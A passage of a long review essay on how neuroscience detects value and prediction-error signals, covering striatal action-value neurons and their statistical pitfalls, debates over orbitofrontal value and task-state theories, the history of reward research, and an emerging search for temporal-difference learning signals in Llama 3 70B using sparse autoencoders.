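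Samejima and colleagues (2005), in *Representation of Action-Specific Reward Values in the Striatum*, looked for neurons that signal the value of an action in two monkeys that turned a handle left or right for water. Each turn earned either 0.2 or 0.07 millilitres, and the chance of the larger amount stayed fixed for each direction during a block of 30 to 150 trials. The unequal blocks were 90-50, 50-90, 50-10 and 10-50, where the first number is the percentage chance for a left turn and the second is the chance for a right turn. The monkeys learned to prefer the left in both the 90-50 and the 50-10 blocks, although a left turn was worth less in the 50-10 blocks. A neuron that signalled the value of a left turn should therefore fire differently in these two blocks, while one that signalled only the choice should fire equally in both.

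Samejima and colleagues analysed 142 neurons that were active while the monkey waited to move. In a regression on the values of the left and right actions, 24 neurons followed only the left value, 31 followed only the right value, and 16 followed the difference between the two. Of the 55 neurons that followed a single value, 43 did not also vary their firing with the monkey's choice or movement speed. Samejima and colleagues concluded that the striatum represents action values, and that this favoured models that store such values over the actor-critic model, whose actor stores none. Other laboratories using similar methods found that 10% to 40% of the neurons they sampled were action-value neurons.

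### Slow drift and false correlations

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, tested the standard regression analysis on neurons that could not carry action values. They simulated a Q-learning agent in a task with four blocks and, separately, neurons whose firing rates drifted at random. They paired each drifting neuron with the action values from one of the simulated sessions. The regression classified 42% of the drifting neurons as action-value neurons, compared with about 10% expected by chance. It also identified 42% of simulated neurons that did carry action values, so it could not tell the two kinds apart.

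Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein got similar results when they paired the same simulated values with recordings from real neurons. The regression found action values in 36% of neurons in the motor cortex of a monkey performing an unrelated task, and in 23% of neurons in the auditory cortex of anaesthetized rats listening to tones.

An agent's estimate of value changes gradually as it learns, and a neuron's firing may also change gradually, for instance because the animal is getting tired or full. Two slowly changing series often rise or fall together by chance over many trials, but the regression treats each of those trials as independent evidence.

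The size of the error depends on the *lag-one correlation*, the correlation between each value in a series and the next. If two unrelated series have lag-one correlations r₁ and r₂, and the resemblance between trials fades steadily as they get further apart, then n trials contain roughly as much information as

n × (1 − r₁r₂) / (1 + r₁r₂)

independent ones. With 200 trials and a lag-one correlation of 0.95 in both series, this is 200 × 0.0975 / 1.9025, or about 10. Accidental correlations between the series then have a standard deviation of about 1/√10, or 0.31. The regression assumes 200 independent trials, expects a standard deviation of only 0.07, and treats any correlation beyond about ±0.14 as significant at the 5% level. Unrelated series exceed that limit about two thirds of the time.

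Collecting more data doesn't lower the false-positive rate. With 2,000 trials, the accidental correlations shrink to about 0.10, but the significance threshold also shrinks, to about 0.04, and the false-positive rate is still two thirds. If the neuron's firing drifts without limit, the rate increases with the number of trials. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein doubled the number of blocks in their simulation and found no fewer false action-value neurons.

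Some laboratories had already tried to correct for this problem. One shuffled each neuron's spike counts within blocks to estimate how large a correlation would arise by chance, and another added the spike counts from previous trials to the regression. In Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein's tests, both corrections still left too many neurons labelled as action-value neurons, because neither removed all of the slow change in firing. Even after neurons that fired differently in two identical blocks were discarded, the analysis labelled 18% of drifting neurons as action-value neurons, compared with an expected 2%.

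### Neurons that follow the policy

A neuron can also pass the test without drifting if it carries a different quantity from learning theory. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated an agent that learns a policy directly, using a method called REINFORCE. For a choice between two actions, the agent stores a single number, W, and takes action 1 with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−W)).

The simulated agent started at W = 0, where it was equally likely to choose either action. From there, a rewarded choice of action 1 raised W by 0.085, which raised P, the probability of choosing action 1, to about 0.52. An unrewarded choice of action 1 lowered W by the same amount. The agent learned to prefer the better action but never estimated what either one was worth.

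A researcher who sees only an agent's choices and rewards can fit a Q-learning model to them and get a smooth curve of "action values" for each action, even if the agent itself contains no such values. The curves will still correlate with the agent's policy, because the agent favours whichever action has been yielding more reward.

If a neuron's firing follows P, it should rise with the fitted value of action 1 and fall with the fitted value of action 2. Spike counts are noisy, so each correlation might reach significance only 30% of the time. If the two tests were independent, both would be significant 9% of the time and exactly one 42% of the time. Researchers normally classify a neuron as an action-value neuron when exactly one is significant, treating the other, non-significant result as proof of no correlation. In the simulation, 38% of the policy neurons met this criterion, and 14%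 correlated with both values in opposite directions. Including the agent's choice in the regression, as many studies do, lowered the 38% to only 36%.

Samejima and colleagues used blocks that separate value from choice on average, but this mistake can still happen with a single noisy neuron. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein could not check the original recordings because the data were not public.

### Better tests and what they found

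To deal with drift, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein correlated each neuron's firing with the action values from its own session and with those from other days. Values from other days are unrelated to the neuron's firing, so those correlations show how large a correlation can be by chance. A neuron passes the test only if its correlation with its own session's values is larger than almost all of its correlations with values from other days.

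They applied this test to another laboratory's recordings from the ventral striatum and ventral pallidum of rats learning a task. The usual regression found action-value neurons in 32% of the data, and the stricter test found them in 3.6%. The stricter test detected only 29% of the simulated neurons that carried action values, but its lower sensitivity is not enough to account for the drop.

For new experiments, they recommended mixing pairs of reward probabilities from trial to trial, with a coloured cue to show which pair applies. The animal would learn each pair gradually, so its estimated values would still drift. Researchers should therefore wait until learning is complete and regress the firing on the actual probabilities, whose order the experimenter has randomised.

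To separate policy from value, they suggested testing each neuron against the sum and the difference of the two reward probabilities. The value of action 1 is half the sum plus half the difference, so a neuron that carries it should follow both. A policy neuron should follow only the difference, and a neuron that signals how good the situation is overall should follow only the sum. The method requires the two probabilities to have equal variance, so that their sum and difference are uncorrelated.

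| Analysis | Action-value neurons it detects | Drifting neurons it mislabels | Policy neurons it mislabels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard regression | 42% | 42% | 38% |
| Comparison with other sessions | 29% | About 10%, as chance predicts | Does not address this |
| Mixed trials, actual probabilities | 59% | 8.5%, as chance predicts | Does not address this |
| Mixed trials, sum and difference | 32% | 0.2% | 5% |

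Even the last method depends on how researchers define an action-value neuron. A neuron's activity might follow any mixture a·Q₁ + b·Q₂. It is purely an action-value neuron if a or b is zero and purely a policy neuron if a = −b, but it could also fall between the two. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein point out that researchers must decide which mixtures count as action-value signals before testing for them, and that this decision is arbitrary.

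Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021) replied in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* by re-analysing their earlier recordings from 27 rats that chose between two arms of a maze. They simulated neurons whose firing changed about as slowly as the real neurons' firing. The ordinary regression mislabelled just over 10% of the simulated neurons, which is more than the expected 5% but much less than in Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein's simulations. The real neurons' spike counts had a lag-one correlation of only about 0.2. But noisy spike counts may hide a slow drift in a neuron's firing, which is hard to measure in a few hundred trials.

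Shin and colleagues then applied four stricter tests that kept the error at about 5%. One was the comparison with other sessions, and another compared each neuron with simulated sessions. The other two kept the real behaviour and scrambled each neuron's firing while preserving how quickly it changed. All the tests except the comparison with other sessions found more action-value neurons than chance would produce in every region but the dorsolateral striatum. The comparison with other sessions found fewer, but still more than chance in several regions, including the striatum, the OFC and the hippocampus. Shin and colleagues consider that test too strict for their data because they used the same four pairs of probabilities in every session and switched the better side at each change of block, so the values on different days resembled one another.

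Their results on policy are less clear. In all the rat regions, the sum of the two action values was represented more strongly than the difference, so the signals cannot be policy alone. But in five of the eight regions, the sum and difference together were represented more strongly than the individual action values. In each region, at most 23% of the neurons that responded to an action value followed neither the sum nor the difference. Shin and colleagues concluded that single neurons carry varying mixtures of these quantities. They found similar mixtures in monkey recordings where the values varied randomly between trials, which rules out slow drift as the explanation. So drift does not account for the value signals in these recordings, but there is little sign of a distinct class of neurons that each store the value of one action.

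In 2025, *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations* reported recordings from 5,109 units in the striatum of eight mice. It concluded that stimulating dopamine neurons is enough to create action-value signals in some striatal neurons. This intervention is better evidence that the signals come from learning than a correlation would be. But the researchers identified the signals using values estimated from a Q-learning model. An agent also learns a policy from the same rewards, so the result can settle whether the signals represent value only if the researchers also ruled out policy.

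### The definition that Hayden and Niv attack

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein limited their criticism to action values in the striatum. Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, doubt that the brain uses economic values by default, though they accept that it can work them out when it has to. They define economic value as a hypothetical scalar, or single number, that reflects the worth of one item or outcome. It is cardinal, which for them means that an option has a value of its own and not merely a rank among the alternatives, and it is in a common currency that covers food, water and free time alike. They do not mean the V of learning theory.

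One of their reasons is that people can make many choices without valuing the options. A thirsty person offered an orange or a car can take the orange without working out what either is worth. People can also compare options one feature at a time. Under the *priority heuristic*, they move on to the next feature only if the current one doesn't settle the choice. This accounts for the choices people make in Allais's gambles, described earlier, without a utility function. The certain million has a much better worst outcome than the gamble, so people take it. In the other pair, the worst outcomes are the same and the chances of winning are close (10% and 11%), so people compare the largest prizes and choose the gamble with the five million prize.

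A system that chooses without computing overall value can still contain signals that correlate with it. Hayden and Niv's example is a swarm of bees looking for a new home. Sites differ in about 20 features, such as size, sunlight and safety from predators, and each scout checks only three or four of these features, and does it poorly. Scouts that find a good site signal its quality to others, and support builds for different sites until one wins. A scientist who recorded the scouts' signals would find that they correlated weakly with site quality, although no bee had combined all 20 features into one value.

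### Circularity, relative codes and the missing test

Researchers infer value from choices, but choices also depend on attention, habit and the previous trial. If a monkey that has just had orange juice now prefers apple, a researcher can say that the value of apple has risen. Hayden and Niv object that if value can change with every recent event, it can fit any behaviour, and so explains no more than the events themselves do.

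Hayden and Niv also imagine neurons that match value perfectly, as measured through preference. To show that these neurons carry value rather than preference, a researcher would need a case where the two differ. But researchers can't identify such a case, because they have no way to measure value apart from preference. Hayden and Niv call this the "neuroeconomic relativity problem". Other researchers have changed people's preferences without changing what the goods were worth, for example by training them to respond to an item. Activity in brain areas associated with value also changed, which suggests that those areas follow preference.

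Their next objection concerns neurons whose responses depend on the alternatives, such as the cells Tremblay and Schultz recorded. A cell that responds strongly to apple only when the alternative is worse seems to carry the result of a comparison. If so, it can't also be the input to that comparison, and the input still has to be found. Hayden and Niv also cite value-difference signals like those Setogawa and colleagues found.

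An OFC cell might also represent an option's identity. Suppose an experiment has only three options and a cell's responses rank them in an order unrelated to their value. In two of the six possible orders, the responses rise or fall steadily with value, so a third of such cells would look like value cells. With four options, the proportion falls to 2 in 24, or about 8%, so this mistake is less likely in experiments with many different offers.

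In a 2016 study, Erin Rich and Joni Wallis trained statistical classifiers on activity in monkeys' orbitofrontal cortex (OFC). The classifiers could tell which of four amounts of juice a picture promised (0.05, 0.10, 0.18 or 0.30 millilitres). This would be possible if the neurons encoded value, but also if each reward evoked its own unrelated pattern. To tell these apart, Hayden and Niv propose showing the monkey two 0.05 ml pictures together, a combination it has never seen. If the neurons encode value, the pair should evoke about the same activity as one 0.10 ml picture, because both offer the same total. If they encode the identity of each reward, there is no reason to expect a match. As far as Hayden and Niv knew in 2021, nobody had run this test.

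The two offers contain the same amount of juice, so the prediction doesn't require value to be proportional to volume, and a neuron that encoded volume would also fit it. To rule that out, an experimenter would have to combine different juices and use the monkey's exchange rate between them.

### How a learner can choose well without values

Hayden and Niv propose instead that the brain often learns a policy directly. They illustrate this with an actor-critic learner choosing among four actions that yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. If the learner starts by choosing all four equally often, the critic learns the average, 2.25 drops. The four actions then produce prediction errors of −1.25, −0.25, +0.75 and +0.75, so the actor becomes less likely to take the first two and more likely to take the last two. As the average rises towards 3, the second action's error falls towards −1.

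The third and fourth actions give the same reward, so the learner loses nothing by favouring either. According to Hayden and Niv, the tie eventually breaks by chance, and the learner then always takes the same one. The actor's weights might be 0, 0.1, 0.95 and 0.2 at one stage, and may end at 0, 0, 1 and 0.

These weights are enough for perfect choices, but they are not values. The fourth action yields as much as the third, yet it has the same final weight as the worst action. The weights also don't show that the second action yields twice as much as the first. The critic stores a value, but it is the value of the situation, about 3 drops by the end, which doesn't show what each action would yield. An investigator who assumed that the learner must store action values could still estimate four of them from its early choices and rewards, and then find parts of the learner that correlated with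 them.

Some experiments suggest that people learn a preference between options rather than a separate value for each. In a 2011 study by Jian Li and Nathaniel Daw, people chose between two options and then saw the payoffs of both. Their behaviour and brain activity in the striatum suggested that they updated the two options in opposite directions, as if adjusting a preference for one over the other. A learner that tracked two separate values would have updated each from its own outcome.

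In a 2015 study, Stefano Palminteri and colleagues had people learn which of two options won money more often and which of two others lost it less often. When people later chose between the worse winning option and the better losing one, they tended to pick the losing one. A learned policy explains this mistake, because people had learned to choose that option and avoid the other, but so does scoring each option against the average of its own pair. The result is therefore evidence against a single scale for all options, but not against stored values in general.

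### Answers to Hayden and Niv

Neuroscientists who think that the brain computes value could already answer the objection about relative codes by appealing to range adaptation. Hayden and Niv consider this but find a code for relative preference simpler. Such a code does not easily explain the menu-invariant cells in the juice experiments or the nearly linear rise in firing. They acknowledge the evidence for menu invariance but say that most results point the other way. A cell that adapts can also fail their definition of value and still satisfy the economists' definition, which does not fix a unit.

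Researchers can reduce the circularity by estimating value from one set of choices and testing it on other data. For example, Stauffer and colleagues used monkeys' choices between gambles to predict an unusual pattern of dopamine responses on trials without a choice. That prediction could easily have failed. The result still doesn't distinguish value from preference, but an economist would reply that subjective value is preference, expressed as a number. On that view, the neuroscientists can claim only that they have found neurons that follow the strength of a preference, and whether the animal has a deeper value behind it is a separate question.

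The experiments with bundles of juice come closest to testing additivity. A code for identity would not predict the similar responses to equally liked bundles. The stimulation experiments are also hard to explain if offer value cells only represent identity, since Ballesta and colleagues predicted the direction of the bias from the range of values on offer.

None of this contradicts Hayden and Niv's claim about default behaviour. A monkey that compares similar amounts of two juices hundreds of times a day may be in exactly the situation where they think a brain would compute values. The juice experiments are better evidence that brains can compute values than that they usually do.

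### Neuroscience methods applied to a microprocessor

It is hard to tell when a neuroscience method is misleading, because nobody knows the correct account of how the brain works. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore applied common neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a processor used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Engineers had reconstructed the complete wiring of its 3,510 transistors and could simulate every one. Jonas and Kording treated three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the processor's behaviours.

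Jonas and Kording disabled one transistor at a time in a simulated microprocessor and checked whether each of three games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The remaining 385 affected some games but not others, and some were necessary for only one. These transistors perform simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that a particular game happens to need when it starts, so it would be misleading to call one a *Donkey Kong* transistor.

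Jonas and Kording then counted each switch from off to on as a spike and plotted every transistor's firing rate against the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors showed strong tuning to brightness, much like neurons in published studies. The researchers knew that the five transistors they displayed had no direct role in setting brightness. They suspected that different stages of the game changed both the picture and the transistors' activity. The action-value analyses can go wrong in the same way when a neuron's activity and an estimated value both change slowly over a session.

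Other methods were partly successful. One tested which regions' activity predicted activity in other regions. It correctly found that the registers, which hold data, influence the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations, but for *Pitfall* it missed the influence in the opposite direction. Another method reduced the activity of all the transistors to six underlying signals, some of which matched the processor's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. Jonas and Kording could recognize the matches because they had a list of 25 known signals for comparison. Even so, they thought these findings revealed little about how the processor handles information.

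They warn against generalizing too freely from processors to brains. A processor has a single type of transistor, while a brain has hundreds of types of neuron, and brain areas may be more specialized. They also simulated only the start of each game, which left many of the processor's functions unused. A task that used one function at a time would have made the effects of removing a transistor easier to interpret, but such tasks are difficult to design for a brain.

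Jonas and Kording believe that testing a hypothesis about a system's structure would be fairly easy if researchers could think of the right one, but the number of possible models of the brain is enormous. They suggest that someone who understood binary numbers well might be able to search the processor for the circuit that adds them.

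## The historical record of whether theory or data came first

The dates only partly support the usual story that theorists had the right idea about value signals in the brain before physiologists found the cells. That story fits Jonas and Kording's suggestion, but several of the most important findings about reward came from researchers who had no equation in mind.

### An electrode in the wrong place

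In late 1953 James Olds was working in Donald Hebb's laboratory in Montreal. He had a doctorate in psychology but almost no experience of brain surgery. Norgren (2015), *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain*, recounts that Olds and Peter Milner, a graduate student, planned to stimulate part of the core of the midbrain and see how rats behaved, but in Olds's first rat the electrode ended up far forward, in the forebrain. Norgren studied in Olds's laboratory in the 1960s and relies partly on what Olds told him. Milner's obituary, White (2018), *Peter M. Milner, 1919–2018*, also attributes the discovery to an accident.

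Olds stimulated a rat's brain whenever it approached one corner of a pen. According to *Brain Centers and Positive Reinforcement*, a University of Michigan report from the 1960s, he more or less expected the rat to avoid the corner, because other researchers had found earlier that year that brain stimulation could act as a punishment. Instead, the rat kept coming back. Curiosity seemed a possible explanation at first, but the experimenters found that they could lead the rat in any direction by stimulating it whenever it took a step the right way, and could teach it a T-shaped maze and then the reverse route.

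Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions of rat brain*, reported that brain stimulation acted as a reward in a Skinner box, where an animal gets a reward by pressing a lever and the experimenter counts the presses. Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, reported later results. Rats that got nothing for pressing the lever pressed it about 25 times in the first hour and five times an hour or less after that. Rats that got stimulation pressed it at least 200 times in the first hour, and up to 7,000 times an hour with the electrode in the best place. One rat pressed it more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again.

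Olds wondered whether the small box merely produced a compulsion to press, so he made hungry rats run a maze to reach the pedal. Their first run of the day took over 100 seconds on average on the first day, and about 50, 30 and 12 seconds on the next three. The rats had received no stimulation yet that day, so they must have remembered what was at the end. Rats also crossed an electrified grid to reach the pedal, enduring more painful shocks than rats that had gone 24 hours without food would endure for a meal.

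The results contradicted the leading theory of reward, which held that a drive such as hunger strongly stimulates the nervous system and that anything that reduces this stimulation is rewarding. Olds concluded that at least one implication of the theory was wrong, since strong stimulation of some parts of the brain was itself rewarding. Of 76 electrodes that he and his colleagues placed to sample the midbrain and forebrain, 36 produced approach and 11 produced avoidance.

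Other scientists had stimulated the same structures in awake animals without making the discovery. In 1936 Erna and Frederic Gibbs reported that stimulation made cats purr at 3 of more than 400 sites, all three in the posterior lateral hypothalamus, where Olds later found the highest rates of pressing. Norgren points out that the Gibbses were studying convulsions, and that the Swiss physiologist Walter Hess, who also stimulated these areas, was interested in how the brain regulates the internal organs. Olds had trained in the psychology of learning and recognized the effect as reward. So the discovery depended on the concept of reinforcement and a way to measure it, but not on a formal theory.

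The discovery of self-stimulation also influenced where physiologists looked next. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* credits the discovery with launching research on reward circuits and describes how drug studies built a consensus that dopamine neurons were crucial to the effect. For *Neurophysiological analysis of brain stimulation reward*, Rolls, Burton and Mora (1980) recorded from the orbitofrontal cortex of monkeys partly because earlier work had implicated it in self-stimulation.

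### Monkeys that did not adjust

The first evidence that the OFC matters for reward came from damaging it. In 1963 Charles Butter and colleagues studied monkeys that learned to respond for a reward and then stopped receiving it. After OFC lesions, the animals' emotional behaviour seemed to change. Butter and Snyder followed this up in 1972 and found that the lesions made monkeys less aggressive and increased their aversive reactions.

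Rolls and Critchley (1996) summarize the other early results, in which monkeys with OFC lesions failed to change what they were doing. The monkeys kept choosing a picture or object after it stopped bringing a reward, and did the same in *reversal learning*, in which the experimenter switches the reward from one object to the other. They also responded on trials when they should have held back.

A related failure appears after devaluation. In the monkey version, some objects go with a preferred food and others with a less preferred one, and the animal eats its fill of the preferred food. Healthy monkeys then switch to the other objects, but monkeys with damage to the central OFC typically keep choosing the objects that go with the food they have just eaten. In *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* (2025), the philosopher David Barack traces this finding to the same early period. The lesioned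 monkeys learn which object goes with which food as well as healthy ones do, and they avoid the food they have eaten when choosing between the foods themselves. The problem seems to lie in using the food's new value to choose between objects.

Lesion researchers needed no mathematics for any of this. They compared damaged and healthy animals before and after a reward changed.

### Taste, smell and satiety

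Thorpe, Rolls and Maddison (1983), in *The orbitofrontal cortex*, recorded from single neurons in awake rhesus monkeys. About 32% of the cells responded to things the monkey saw, usually within 100 to 200 milliseconds, and about 9% responded to tastes. Most of these cells responded to some foods or unpleasant objects and not to others. Rolls (2025), in *The Orbitofrontal Cortex*, adds that some cells with visual responses could reverse them after a single trial when the link between a sight and its reward changed, so those cells were not following the object's appearance alone.

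In another 1996 paper, Hugo Critchley and Edmund Rolls reported that OFC neurons responded to odours associated with juices, and that the response to an odour weakened after the monkey had drunk its fill of the matching juice. According to Rolls, satiety hardly affects responses in earlier sensory areas, but reduces them to zero in the OFC. The smell stays the same while its value to the monkey falls, so the weaker response is good evidence of a value signal. The paper came ten years before Padoa-Schioppa and Assad's juice experiment.

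The satiety results cannot show how many drops of one juice are worth a drop of another. Economics supplied that measure and the idea of using choices to find it. Rolls, whose work began with taste and hunger, still rejects part of the economic account. He holds that the OFC represents the value of each specific reward on the same scale but does not convert the rewards into a common currency.

### Task states

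A different theory of the OFC came from reinforcement learning. A learning agent has to know which state it is in before it can look up a value or update one, and some states are hidden, so the agent has to infer them. In 2014 Robert Wilson and colleagues proposed that the OFC represents such task states.

Reversal learning shows why this might matter. Suppose object A has always brought a reward worth 1 and object B has brought nothing, and the reward then switches to B. A learner that stores one value per object, with a learning rate of 0.1, reduces A's value by a tenth after each failure, so the value takes seven failures to fall below one half. Another learner might store two states, one in which A is rewarded and one in which B is rewarded. It could infer from a single failure that the state has changed, and pick B. On this theory, monkeys with OFC damage treat the two states as one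 and have to relearn the values slowly, using older circuits such as those of the basal ganglia, a group of deep brain structures that includes the striatum.

In 2016 Nicolas Schuck and colleagues tested the theory with brain scans. People saw a face and a house superimposed on each other, and judged whether one of them was old or young. When the age changed, they had to switch to the other category. They therefore had to remember the current category, the previous category and their previous response, none of which was on the screen. Only the medial OFC carried information about all three. Wilson and colleagues had tentatively suggested the lateral OFC, so the theory predicted the kind of signal better than its location. The task also had no explicit rewards, which makes the result hard to explain as a value signal.

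Moneta, Grossman and Schuck (2024), in *Representational spaces in orbitofrontal and ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, cite evidence that OFC damage in rats changes dopamine responses as the theory predicts. In monkeys, some OFC neurons follow the rule that currently applies. Monkeys with OFC lesions learn rules in a card-sorting task more slowly and switch between them less often, although they can still do it.

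The theory has several weaknesses. Other regions, including the hippocampus and the anterior cingulate cortex, also represent task states, so the theory doesn't explain what is special about the OFC. Mark Baxter and colleagues trained monkeys to pick one kind of picture four times in a row to get a reward, then the other kind once, and start again. Nothing on the screen indicated which strategy applied, yet monkeys with extensive OFC lesions did as well as healthy ones. Barack infers from this that a monkey can represent hidden states without its OFC.

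Reversal learning has also become weaker evidence. In more recent studies, killing OFC neurons with toxins produced no reversal deficit. Barack counts this against value theory, because reversal requires an animal to update values. It is also a problem for task-state theory, whose proponents considered its explanation of the deficit one of its main successes.

Moneta and colleagues describe a further difficulty from their own group's experiments. People learned how many points different colours and directions of motion were worth, and a cue then told them whether colour or motion counted. In the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the researchers could detect both the value of the options and which feature counted, even though they had matched the value between the two conditions. They also found traces of the value that the ignored feature would have had. In reinforcement-learning theory, a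 state should contain only what the agent needs to predict reward, so it should not include the value of an ignored feature.

### Evidence that each theory leaves aside

Value theorists rely mostly on recordings during choice and on stimulation of the OFC, while task-state theorists rely mostly on imaging, cells whose activity tracks rules, and the effects of lesions. Barack argues that each group treats evidence as relevant if it comes from behaviour that seems to require the computation its theory assigns to the OFC. Such a theory helps researchers decide what to measure, but also gives them a reason to disregard other results.

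His main example of this concerns learning. Monkeys with OFC damage can learn which new objects bring rewards and remember the ones they already knew, which is surprising if the OFC stores value. Padoa-Schioppa answers that value in choice differs from value in learning, and that the monkeys in his experiments are no longer learning. He and a colleague place the value cells in the central OFC. Barack notes that they cited reports that damage there did not impair choices after satiety, which lowers the value of an option, but did not treat these reports as a problem. Other studies that Barack reviews did find an impairment, so the disagreement is partly about which lesion studies to believe.

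Task-state theorists have responded in a similar way. After Baxter's results, Eric Knudsen and Joni Wallis proposed that the OFC only sets up or updates the values of task states, which other regions can represent. This explains why lesioned monkeys can follow hidden strategies, but not why they can learn initial values. Barack expects that defenders could answer by distinguishing between setting up a value and updating it.

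Researchers can reasonably disregard evidence that concerns a different function, and the theories themselves independently support the distinction between choice and learning. Disregarding evidence is less reasonable if researchers draw each new distinction only after a result that doesn't fit the theory, because then few results could refute it. Barack's case would be stronger if he had counted which findings each group cites. He discusses selected papers, and value theorists do cite several of the contrary findings.

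Still, a result can take decades to become central to a theory. Researchers reported the reversal deficits in the 1960s and early 1970s, and task-state theorists made them central around 2014. Barack credits this shift to the combination of old lesion data, mathematical models and new experiments in rats, not to any new instrument.

### Value and task states in trained networks

Moneta and colleagues think that both theories describe parts of a single code, and look for support in artificial networks trained by reward. A *deep Q-network* takes an image, such as a frame of a video game, passes it through many layers of simple units, and outputs an estimated value for each action. Its designers specify the reward but don't tell it which features of the game matter.

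In a network trained on Atari games, the last layer before the output grouped frames partly by their predicted value and partly by how they looked or what strategy they required. A later study of the same network found that its late layers reflected features such as the positions of the ball and the two paddles in *Pong*. The late layers of AlphaZero, a chess-playing network, represent the value of the position, whether the player is in check, and whether the opponent can capture the queen. In another network, trained to find rewards in space, only 10% to 50% of the units tracked value, and activity in other units was also closely related to how well the network performed.

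Researchers train a deep Q-network to output values, so its value signals are unsurprising. The features that resemble task states are more informative, because researchers did not train the network to produce them. They suggest that learning to predict reward in a complicated environment tends to produce both kinds of signal. If so, a researcher who tested the OFC only for value, or only for task states, could find that signal and miss the other.

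It is less clear that the OFC works like these networks. Moneta and colleagues acknowledge that few studies have compared the two directly. The study of *Pong* made this comparison and found no link between the network's late layers and activity in people's orbital and medial prefrontal cortex.

### Which findings needed a theory

The table covers the main findings in this field. "Theory" means the formal theory that researchers either used to look for the finding or applied to it later.

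| Finding | What researchers knew before applying the theory | What the theory added | Whether they revised the theory afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-stimulation, 1954 | Rats work for current at certain brain sites | Learning theory later offered a possible mechanism, an artificial prediction error | Not because of this finding, though it contradicted the older drive theory |
| Effects of OFC lesions, from 1963 | Monkeys keep choosing objects after the reward changes | Task-state theory explained this as a confusion of two states | Yes. Some theorists now limit the OFC to setting or updating the values of states |
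| Value cells in the OFC, 1983 to 2006 | Cells respond to foods, and satiety weakens their responses | Exchange rates between juices, and separate variables for offers and choices | Yes. Researchers added range adaptation and separated choice value from learning value |
| Dopamine responses, 1986 to 1997 | The response moves from the juice to the cue | An equation for the size and timing of the response | Yes. Newer versions include inferred states, distributions of reward and errors about other events |
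| Action values in the striatum, 2005 | Some cells fire while a monkey waits to move | A number for each action, to compare with firing | Partly. Stricter tests suggest mixtures of value and policy |
| Delayed rewards in people, 2007 | The same brain regions respond to many rewards | A discount curve for each person | No, but the idea of a separate impulsive system lost support |
| Hidden task states in the OFC, 2016 | OFC lesions disrupt reversal learning | A list of hidden features to look for | Yes. The proposed location moved, and other regions turned out to carry similar signals |

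Researchers did not need a formal theory to discover self-stimulation, the lesion deficits or the satiety responses. In each case they could see the effect by comparing two conditions, such as a hungry monkey and a full one. They did need ideas about reward, and the purring cats show how easily a laboratory without such ideas could miss such an effect.

Researchers found the main dopamine responses without a formal theory, but needed one to interpret them. Schultz and his colleagues had seen the response move from juice to cue before theorists interpreted it as a temporal-difference error. Researchers also observed the reversal deficits before they could interpret them, but that interpretation took decades and is still disputed.

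Other findings depended on a theory from the start, because researchers had to calculate a quantity before they could look for it. Nobody could have seen from the raw spikes that a cell's firing followed the value of an action the monkey didn't take. Researchers found optimistic and pessimistic dopamine neurons only after the distributional algorithm had predicted them. The juice experiments needed less theory than their reputation suggests. Researchers had to calculate the juices' relative value from the monkeys' choices, but the experiments involved no gambles, so they didn't need all of expected utility theory.

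Findings that depend on a calculated quantity are also easier to get wrong, as the false detections of action values in the striatum show. The satiety experiments used no learning model that could mislead researchers, but they could reveal much less about what the cells computed.

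## Searches for value and prediction error in language models

Language models are a harder test than the Atari networks, which had to output values. Developers train a language model to predict the next piece of text and then adjust it with examples and rewards, and neither stage normally requires the finished model to output a value or a prediction error. Since 2024 several groups have looked for these signals using the neuroeconomists' method of fitting a model to behaviour and searching for activity that tracks the fitted model's variables.

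### What researchers can read inside a model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its output to the numbers, which are called activations. Meta's Llama 3 70B has 80 layers and keeps 8,192 numbers for each token. Researchers often call one position in the list a "neuron", but it has little in common with a brain cell, so "unit" is a safer word.

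A researcher can read every activation in a model at once, run exactly the same input twice, and change any activation by any amount. No physiologist can do this with a brain. Interpreting the activations is still difficult, because a concept usually involves many units, each of which usually helps to represent many other concepts.

A *sparse autoencoder* is a common way to deal with this. It is a small separate network that rewrites each list of activations as a combination of *features*, only a few of which are active at a time. Its training minimizes

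(error in rebuilding the activations)² + β × (a penalty that grows with the features' total activity).

The first term keeps the features faithful to the original activations, and the second pushes most features to zero. If the method works, each feature corresponds to something a person can recognize. A researcher can set a feature to zero, rebuild the activations without it, and put them back into the model to see what changes.

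### A learner fitted to Llama's choices

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 3 70B simple reward tasks in text. The model's weights stayed the same, so it could learn only from the record of earlier choices and rewards in its prompt.

In the main task, Llama chose Left or Right, which led to a state called Apple or Orange but gave no reward. It then chose Left or Right again and received a reward. A learner that considers only immediate reward has no reason to prefer either first choice. Suppose the best second choice earns a reward of 4 in the Apple state and 2 in the Orange state. With a discount factor of 0.9, a Q-learner eventually assigns a value of 3.6 to the first choice that leads to Apple and 1.8 to the one that leads to Orange, so it favors the choice that leads to Apple.

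Llama played 100 games of 30 rounds, with random choices in the first seven rounds of each game to make it explore. It did better than chance and often found the best sequence, while a smaller version with 8 billion parameters did not improve. Demircan and colleagues fitted three models to the choices and scored their predictions, with lower scores meaning better predictions. Q-learning scored 2,729, a version that ignored future rewards scored 2,864, and a model that repeated past choices scored 5,745, which was worse than chance. Llama's choices therefore looked most like a Q-learner's, but as with the simulated policy learner, a good fit doesn't show that Llama stores Q-values.

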